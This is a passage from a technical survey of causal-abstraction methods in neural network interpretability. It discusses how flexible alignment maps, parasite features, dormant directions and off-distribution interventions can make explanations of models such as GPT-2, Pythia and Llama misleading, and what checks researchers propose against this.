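The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests whether it can by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible network, in which every layer can be undone exactly. This network is trained in the same way as a rotation, and adding or widening layers makes it more flexible.

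In a repeat of the hierarchical equality experiment, the scores for the two equality relations again fell sharply by the third layer when the map was a rotation. With a ten-layer reversible map, the scores were close to 1 at every layer. The apparent evidence that the relations are present early and gone later therefore depended on the choice of map. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained this information but the map was not powerful enough to use it.

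In an equality network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80% at the first layer. The network had not been trained to compare objects, so the map must have learned much of the comparison itself.

The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and the indirect object identification task. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John ... Mary gave") or ABBA ("Mary and John ... John gave"). Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet with an eight-layer map at the middle layer, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the trained models that failed the task, those with 31 and 70 million weights, but the alignment was less accurate than before training. This may be because the activations of such small models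 become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the inputs harder for the map to distinguish.

The researchers also followed the 410-million-weight model through training. It began to master the task around step 3,000, but the eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. The rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

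### The dilemma

This last result seems to favor rotations, since a good explanation of how a model does a task should fit better once the model can do it. But the researchers say they cannot formalize this intuition. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may do part of the task.

The resulting problem is called the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways. With more flexible maps, a high score may reflect what the map has learned to compute rather than what the network computes. No established principle determines how much flexibility is right. Probes raise the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never performs, and researchers argued for years about how powerful probes should be without settling the question.

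The case for linear maps rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces that a rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found variables encoded this way in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks. Because these studies assumed linearity, they show that linear encodings are common but not how many non-linear ones they missed. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained language model.

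Some apparent counterexamples are compatible with linear maps. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane containing the circle. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols are a clearer exception. They represent each symbol by the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence by the vector's size.

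In a simplified version, a symbol in first place adds 10 units along its own direction, A's or B's, and a symbol in second place adds 1. The activation for AB is then (10, 1), and the activation for BA is (1, 10). Swapping the first symbol from BA into AB should give BB, which is (0, 11). This requires changing AB's activation by (−10, 10), but the activations for AB and BA differ by only (−9, 9). A swap in rotated coordinates can't move AB's activation farther than the distance between the two, so no rotation can make this swap exactly.

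### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can fit even if each variable has to match whole neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Of the 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR, the researchers tested two and found 159 ways to match their variables to the network with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each formula.

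A search in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, even though a network could contain two copies. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, so there are few chances to refute a wrong match. Still, two different algorithms had perfect IIA scores on the same network, so IIA gave no reason to prefer either one.

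Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

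A language model is far wider than these networks but also performs far more tasks, and these differences have opposite effects on the number of valid explanations. Nobody can count the explanations exhaustively at that size. However, the researchers tested a network with two layers of 128 units that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the problem doesn't disappear as soon as networks grow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the same network can align with the same high-level model in several ways.

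Conflicting explanations also arise in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that analyzed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. Such conflicts matter more for understanding how a network works than for predicting or controlling it, where either explanation might be good enough.

### Keeping the map linear

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis do this in PSI because non-linear maps "weaken what a successful abstraction certifies".

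Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect a direction that separates the inputs by some property to a direction that changes the output, even if the model itself never connects the two.

Suppose a number *g* in a model's activations is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and the model never uses it to choose a verb form. The model makes the next verb plural if another number, *s*, is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so *s* is −1 for both. A linear map can rewrite these activations as the coordinates *g* and *s* − *g*, which are −1 and 0 for "the man". If we replace *g* with 1, its value for "the woman", and keep *s* − *g* at 0, then *s* becomes 1. The model then writes "are", as if the subject's gender controlled whether the verb is singular or plural.

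A rotation is less flexible. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and swapping one coordinate would raise *s* only to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. But if *g* were −2 for men and 2 for women, the same rotation and swap would raise *s* to 1 and make the verb plural.

Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a *parasite feature*. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along one direction and the other direction reliably controls the output. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

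They then searched for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a feature through which a subject's gender strongly influenced whether the next verb was singular or plural. This is an implausible explanation of how the model chooses verbs.

The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case because a model could plausibly use one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a one-dimensional rotation could not align the carry well, but the slightly more flexible map could. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane the map had found at layer 20. One diagonal of the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In ordinary runs, every sum lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, so the carry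 signal did not appear to cause the change of 10.

Two more tests support this reading. Removing the plane lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which make no sense as a carry. The removal test isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama could also still store a carry in a non-linear form, but a successful swap was not enough to show that it uses this one.

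### Comparing with random networks and false algorithms

Even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people in social situations to a dead salmon. Standard analyses of the salmon's brain scans identified regions as predictors of social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

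One such test is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. It would immediately reveal the problem with the eight-layer map, which scored 100% on random models. It is also useful for linear maps in large models, since the random LLaMA-7B contained accidental structure. The main drawback is that it requires a second search at every site, which roughly doubles the computation.

However, running the search on an untrained copy may not reveal a parasite feature, because training may create the clean directions that the map connects. The search would then fail on the untrained copy, and the result on the trained model would look genuine. A better control is to test a false algorithm on the trained model. For addition, this could be an algorithm whose carry adds a number other than 10. If it fits as well as the hypothesized algorithm, the score is not evidence for the hypothesis.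 Researchers have used similar control tasks for probes, and some have applied them to causal abstraction.

### Preferring simpler maps

Another possibility is to choose the simplest map that works. In the largest Pythia model, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the model learned the task. This trend is more informative than one score from one map. However, deciding what counts as simple is difficult, because different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

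They also argue that a good explanation should be hard to vary. By their definition, no small change to the explanation *E* should increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. This sets an exchange rate between accuracy and complexity, but the rate depends on how we measure complexity. A single direction in Alpaca's residual stream has 4,095 free parameters. Even at one bit each, describing them would take more bits than 1,000 yes-or-no answers contain. A wider model would incur a larger penalty even if it stored the variable just as simply, so counting parameters becomes a worse measure of simplicity as models grow.

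Simplicity was not enough to identify a single explanation in the XOR experiments either. It is sensible to distrust a ten-layer map when a rotation does almost as well, but simplicity is not enough to choose between explanations that are closer in complexity.

### Requiring predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction, have replied to the theorem. They compare it with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense if a map gives reliable control over the network, and they do not try to avoid this conclusion with a stricter definition. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

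The maps in the theorem are complicated, and reversible networks sometimes failed to learn them, as with the algorithm that stores the first object. But the same kind of map easily fitted the equality relations and the order of names, so difficulty in training does little to prevent a flexible search from fitting any algorithm.

Their stronger argument is that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child learns to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying the child uses the general algorithm for hierarchical equality. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map that only lists the right activation for each known pair, as in the yes-or-no network above, gives us no basis for predicting what will happen with arrows.

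The IOI experiment supports this argument. The flexible maps scored well on new sentences with familiar names, so they had done more than memorize the training examples. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that never appeared in training. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it guarantees a map only for someone who already knows how the network responds to every input.

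Transfer tests are also practical for large models, because they need no second search. But a parasite feature could pass them. The feature linking gender to verb number worked on held-out sentences, and it would probably work on any new noun that the model represents as masculine or feminine. To detect it, researchers need to test whether the model itself uses the connection, for example by removing the subspace or by mapping its effects as Sutter and colleagues did.

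## When an intervention works by an unintended route

Both directions in a parasite feature vary in ordinary runs, but an intervention can also work through a direction that hardly varies otherwise. In an older paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a swap involving such a direction can change the answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts by switching on a path that the model does not ordinarily use.

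### Borrowing an effect from an idle direction

The argument combines a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on later computation, with a *dormant* direction, which can change the output but has practically the same value on every ordinary input. Swapping the value along either direction alone does not change the output. Swapping it along a direction halfway between them can, because this transfers a difference in the disconnected part to the dormant part.

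A network with three hidden units shows how this works. It receives one number, *x*, and returns it unchanged:

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries *x* to the output. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
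| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The base's coordinate along it is $1/\sqrt2$ and the source's is $5/\sqrt2$, so the swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to the hidden units. The dormant unit now has the value 2, which no input produces, and it contributes 4 to the output. The result looks like a successful swap of *x*, but $h_3$ still has the base's value.

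In a transformer, such directions are likely to be found in the feed-forward blocks. Each block in GPT-2 Small expands a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, then compresses the result back to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the block's output. These disconnected directions still carry information from the residual stream. The block can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including one that a later component reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most blocks between a component that sends a signal and one that receives it, even if the block has no part in the task.

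### The measurements that exposed it

Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The heads that signal the repeated name's position are in layers 7 and 8, and heads in later layers use the signal to choose the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. They used DAS to learn two directions for the repeated name's position, one inside this block and one in the residual stream just after it.

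The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed on average, followed by how often the model answered with the wrong name after the swap. Removal above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

| Swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| whole vector | −8%, 0% | 124%, 55% |
| learned direction | 47%, 4% | 141%, 75% |
| learned direction without its disconnected part | 14%, 0.2% | 128%, 63% |
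| disconnected part alone | 0%, 0% | 14%, 0.4% |

Swapping the block's whole vector slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the block as a whole does not carry the signal. Yet one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference, and most of that effect vanished without a part that cannot influence anything by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. (Later components together read every direction of the residual stream, so "disconnected" there means only that the three main name-choosing heads do not read it.)

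Larger subspaces behaved the same way. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the block removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% once Makelov and colleagues separated the disconnected parts from the rest. They also trained DAS on the activations of a version of the block with random weights, and added only the change caused by the swap to the real block's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. Since DAS can find an effective direction even when the block's weights are random, finding one is poor evidence about what the block has learned.

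Researchers took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL can recall, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and learned one direction for each pair. Swapping the value along that direction between the two prompts often changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from the model's output, and swapping the block's whole vector had a negligible effect. Swapping along one direction corresponds to a small edit of the block's weights, which may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that apparently did not store them.

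### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra and agree that such directions will be common in feed-forward blocks, but they reject the word "illusion". They see the phenomenon as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" that a good method should be able to find.

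They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects good directions too. In the three-unit network, the output reads the hidden units with weights (0, 2, 1). The part of the $h_3$ direction that affects the output is therefore (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder is disconnected. Swapping with this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that plainly carries *x* loses 80% of its effect under this test.

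That result depends on leaving the vector short. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues note the original code does, removes the loss, because the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. But after rescaling, the misleading direction passes the test too. Its shortened vector also points along (0, 2, 1), so with only one output number, rescaling makes the two vectors identical. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs, so the test can still tell directions apart there, and the fall from 47% to 14% still needs an explanation.

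The deeper objection is that what counts as the ordinary mechanism depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that if we rotate the axes of the three-unit network, the halfway direction can take over the role of $h_3$. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which one can read as copying *x* in two ways. If no set of axes is privileged, both readings are correct. Wu and colleagues want explanations to follow the *data-induced submanifold*, the set of activations that inputs can produce, which here is the line of points (*x*, 0, *x*). Variation along that line usually includes a part that later layers ignore, even when the explanation is good.

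They also think the experimental evidence is weak. They see changing 4% of answers as a failure to find any structure, since the model gets about 92% of the questions right. The other measure, the share of the preference removed, can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference without changing the answer. But the actual shift was larger. GPT-2 initially favored the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 47% of that preference leaves roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components of a circuit often contribute to the same task, so three such contributions would be enough to change the answer.

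The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction that only makes the model return the source's answer would pass this test, even though it might fail on every other fact. The experiment on names avoided this problem by testing on sentences with new names, places and templates.

Wu and colleagues then ran DAS throughout GPT-2 on the same task. For the position of the repeated name, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% inside the feed-forward block, similar to what Makelov and colleagues had found. They traced the signal to attention, since IIA rose from 11% at the input to layer 8 to 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer. No single head in that layer scored above 0%. The two most important heads together scored below 20%,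 and nearly all the heads were needed to reach the full score.

The two sides agree on where the signal is, but they disagree about how to interpret a direction that works only by activating a normally inactive path. Makelov and colleagues treat attention heads and feed-forward blocks as natural units of explanation, and they find it implausible that every block along the way contains two strong signals that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues see no reason to favor those units and would regard a well-supported case as a discovery of latent causal structure. The dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the output, but the experiment with random weights favors Makelov and colleagues if the goal is to understand how the model reaches its answers in ordinary runs.

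Sutter and colleagues note that their own examples differ in two ways. The steering direction of a parasite feature is active in ordinary runs, and it belongs to a different concept from the one that separates the inputs. It is harder to defend calling the combination latent structure when that implies that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

### Activations that no input produces

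Both successful swaps in the three-unit network move the activations off the line (*x*, 0, *x*), even the swap of $h_3$, which seemed harmless. This is a general problem. Suppose the natural activations fill a disk of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the swapped axes avoids this. The study also found measurable divergence in three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS on the price task.

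Divergence is harmless if it does not change what later layers compute. For example, if they depend only on the sign of a coordinate, changing it from −0.2 to −3 makes no difference. Whether divergence misleads also depends on the claim being tested. The activation (3, 2, 1) gives the same output as the natural activation (5, 0, 5), so the swap supports the claim that this direction can control the output, but not the claim that it carries *x* in ordinary runs.

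Another small circuit in the study shows how an intervention can succeed through the wrong unit. It has four inputs, *a* to *d*, and three units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\,0.75a+0.25b+0.5d-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\,b-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\,a+b-c-d)$$

The circuit answers "A" if any unit is above zero. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_2$. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The input (0, 0, 1, 1) then activates $u_1$, one of the units that normally produce "A". The input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and activates only $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural inputs. Both answers change to "A" as intended, so the output alone doesn't show that one of them depended on $u_3$.

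A hidden path can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of this circuit, a context value normally has to exceed 1 before the answer becomes "C". After the intervention, 0.75 is enough. Testing only lower context values would not reveal this change, and nobody can test every context.

Adding a vector can move activations much further from natural ones than swapping does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering vectors in a Qwen and a Llama model. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two conditions. At natural length, they had little effect.

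### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream of GPT-2, the learned direction removed 141% of the preference and the whole vector only 124%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping everything. So if one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest should push the output back by about twice the effect of the whole. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, the whole vector had an effect of −8% and one direction 47%, so the rest should contribute about −55%. These are the two cancelling signals that Makelov and colleagues considered implausible.

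The training objective encourages this. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a swap makes the predicted answer more probable, even after the swap's effect exceeds that of using the source input. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one direction in the last activation before the output moved the preference between "terrible" and "great" three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models.

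The whole-vector swap is a useful check because it needs no training. If it has no effect at a site where a learned direction has a large one, the direction needs further investigation. IIA often hides this difference because it records only which answer scores highest. A larger effect from the direction also doesn't prove that the intervention works by an unintended route, since the rest of the vector might counteract the direction as part of the model's normal computation.

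### Testing the checks on hidden paths planted by researchers

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden paths to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. The paths were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. After each of 1.4 million interventions, switching the paths off showed whether the answer had depended on them.

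DAS readily used the planted paths. On the pronoun task, when the paths pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, they supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of successful swaps in all four models. For verbs, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share fell to 0.2–7% in GPT-2 and 47–76% in Qwen.

Greater distance from natural activations at the site of the swap did not reliably indicate that a swap had succeeded through a hidden path. On the pronoun task, the standard distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Swaps that used a planted path were often closer to natural activations than genuine swaps were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a hidden path, while the ordinary route often needs a larger one.

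Checking further along the network worked better. This check limits every later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted path pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. First moving the later activations toward similar natural ones helped in most cases, but not for pronouns in Qwen, where none of the checks tried was reliable.

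The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including DAS, depended heavily on neurons outside their range. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on the verb task in Qwen looked suspicious. These figures are lower bounds, because the same check detected 80–94% of the planted paths that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that did not.

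### Are hidden paths more common in larger models?

Such paths can occur in more places in a larger model. In each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on the block's output. In LLaMA-7B, at least 6,912 of 11,008 have no effect. That is a slightly smaller share, but it gives DAS three times as many of these dimensions to combine with others. A deeper model can also have more blocks between the component that sends a signal and the one that reads it. A search that keeps the best score over many sites also has more chances to pick a misleading one.

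The experiments do not settle whether this makes hidden paths more common in practice. On the verb task, DAS relied more on planted paths in the larger models, with a share of 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B and 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B. This suggests that a search in a larger model may be more likely to exploit a hidden path that exists, but because researchers planted these paths, the result does not show how often such paths arise on their own. Without planted paths, the suspicious cases appeared in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Pythia-6.9B, which is about the same size, so size alone cannot explain them.

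Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, as most studies of large models already do. Everything earlier layers have computed at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass a swap there the way it bypassed GPT-2's feed-forward block. This removes one source of misleading directions, though parasite features can still occur there.

### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

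One remedy is to add a penalty to DAS for producing unusual activations. For each swap, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* averages natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce, then penalizes distance from that average. On the price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In simulated data, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless divergence from misleading divergence, and it applies at the site of the swap, where Liu and Chen found distance to be a poor guide.

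They applied a penalty to the later layers instead and tested it on GPT-2. For the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range planted paths fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate dropped from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could evidently find the model's own mechanism all along, but the planted path was easier to use. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made success rarer, but more than 90% of the remaining successes still relied on planted paths.

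When a variable can take many values, such as a number or a day of the week, its natural activations may lie along a curve. A straight line between two of them then passes through points that no input produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two approaches on a model that infers a probability distribution from examples. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions far from the intended kind of distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it.

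## Whether an explanation holds beyond the inputs it was fitted on

A researcher can check an explanation of the hierarchical equality task on every input if there are only three possible objects. A 20-token prompt for Llama-3.1 can take about 10¹⁰² forms. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still too many to list. Researchers therefore usually test a causal model on one or a few templates, such as a question about whether a price lies between two bounds, and vary only the numbers or names. A good average score doesn't show which of these inputs the explanation fits, or whether it still holds when the question is worded differently.

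### What an average score can hide

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an explanation fails occasionally on every kind of input, or that it is exact on some inputs and wrong on others. Li and colleagues found the second pattern in GPT-2 Small, which they had fine-tuned to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where *a*, *b* and *c* are comparisons between tokens in the prompt, such as whether the second and fourth tokens match.

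The first hypothesis was deliberately too simple, with the final answer as its only variable. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at the last token. It also found a direction at an earlier token, in layer 7, that scored about 0.78.

That direction apparently carries only *c*. After a swap, the network combines *c* from the source with the value of "a and b" from the base, while the hypothesis predicts that it will give the source's complete answer. The table shows when the network's output matches that prediction.

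| "a and b" in the base | "a and b" in the source | Predicted answer | Network's answer | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | the source's *c* | the source's *c* | always |
| true | true | true | true | always |
| false | true | true | the source's *c* | only if *c* is true |
| true | false | the source's *c* | true | only if *c* is true |

Each comparison is true half the time, so "a and b" is true for a quarter of the inputs. Base and source differ on its value in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of pairs, and half of those swaps fail. A direction that carried only *c* would therefore score about 0.81, close to the DAS result.

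The variable seems aligned because "a and b" is false for three quarters of the inputs, where the answer is simply *c*. All the failures occur where base and source differ on "a and b", so this is the variable missing from the hypothesis. Li and colleagues added it, and DAS located it almost perfectly at another token in layer 7. An imperfect match for "a and b" in layer 5 then led them to the variable *a* in the same way. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole algorithm from a hypothesis that contained only the answer.

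### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues draw a graph to find such patterns without knowing them in advance. Each point is an input that the model answers correctly, and a line joins two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. They look for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present, whereas *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* required all of them.

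Finding the largest fully connected group is NP-hard. Li and colleagues use a shortcut that starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time, so it may miss the largest group. Building the graph also takes a lot of computation. A sample of 512 prompts needs 261,632 swaps, and doubling the sample roughly quadruples that number.

The search selects each group for high IIA, so a high IIA within a group is expected. The last step is therefore to train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either properties that a person has labelled or features from a sparse autoencoder. Both versions predicted the groups well in the logic task. But the labelled properties there were the truth values of *a*, *b* and *c*, so the researchers had already supplied properties that would describe the groups simply. They acknowledge that the method works within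 a task that a person has described, and they tested it mostly on hypotheses with one variable.

They also applied it to a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt lists ten people who each fill a container with a drink, then asks who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model finds the person by their place in the list. The graph for this hypothesis at layer 15 had only 24% of the possible lines. The well-explained group was mainly questions about the first three people and the last one, and the hypothesis often failed for the six in between. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already found this pattern by checking each place separately, but here it emerged from the graph.

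On new prompts, the rule "first three or last" selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, while a classifier based on autoencoder features selected inputs with an IIA of 98%. So the model's activations seem to contain information about when the hypothesis applies, beyond a person's place in the list.

The result for the languages of cities is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a language subspace in Llama-3.1-8B, but its IIA on held-out cities was only 14.3%. The graph contained a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace preserves a few coarse language clusters. However, the same groups could appear even if the subspace didn't represent language at all, because a swap that did nothing would still succeed between two English-speaking cities and fail between an English-speaking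 and a Spanish-speaking one. The list task avoids this problem because most swaps within its well-explained group should change the answer.

### Different causal models for different inputs

If one causal model fits only some inputs, another may fit the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested this on a GPT-2 Small they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The task has 1,000 inputs, so they could run every swap.

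Some of the causal models store one of the numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and others store the sum of two. A trivial model stores only the final total, so it doesn't describe the steps in between. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every non-trivial model fitted partially. Of the models that store a partial sum, *x* + *y* fitted best, probably because GPT-2 can add the first two numbers before it reaches the third.

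A *combined causal model* assigns each input to one of the simpler models, including the trivial one. Its *strength* is the share of inputs that it explains non-trivially:

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA but a strength of zero, while using one detailed model for every input gives a strength of 1 but usually lowers IIA. Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum IIA and then search for the assignment that explains the most inputs.

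Their other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not *x* and *y*)", with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA of 1, no single model explained more than half of the inputs. One combination of models explained 48 inputs, and another explained 56. When they accepted an IIA of 0.8, every model explained all 64 on its own, so a score of 0.8 on this task could not distinguish between the hypotheses.

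Some of the gain is automatic, since a choice between two models should cover at least as many inputs as either model alone. The search also counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. For a language model, the assignment would need a rule that covers new inputs, as Li and colleagues' classifier does. Without such a rule, a combined model only records which model worked on each past input and can't predict which algorithm the network will use on a new one.

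### One task, several circuits

Circuit studies show that a good score can hide a mixture of mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition prompts, prompts about which object is in which box, and an equal mixture of the two. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct answer each circuit preserves. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score of 0 matches a model in which all circuit components take their values from another prompt.

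| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performs as well as the specialised ones, but it combines two mechanisms rather than using one general mechanism for both tasks. All but 2% of its connections also appear in at least one of the specialised circuits. Someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for a single general mechanism.

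Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within a single task. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. About three quarters of the pairs came from the box task, so the totals depend heavily on it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In the task of completing a repeated sequence, every circuit worked on the other variants.

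Other studies also found that the template matters. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 Small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two clear groups, depending on the template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports families of circuits for indirect object identification. These circuits can evidently share parts, since one attention head does almost the same job whichever name comes first.

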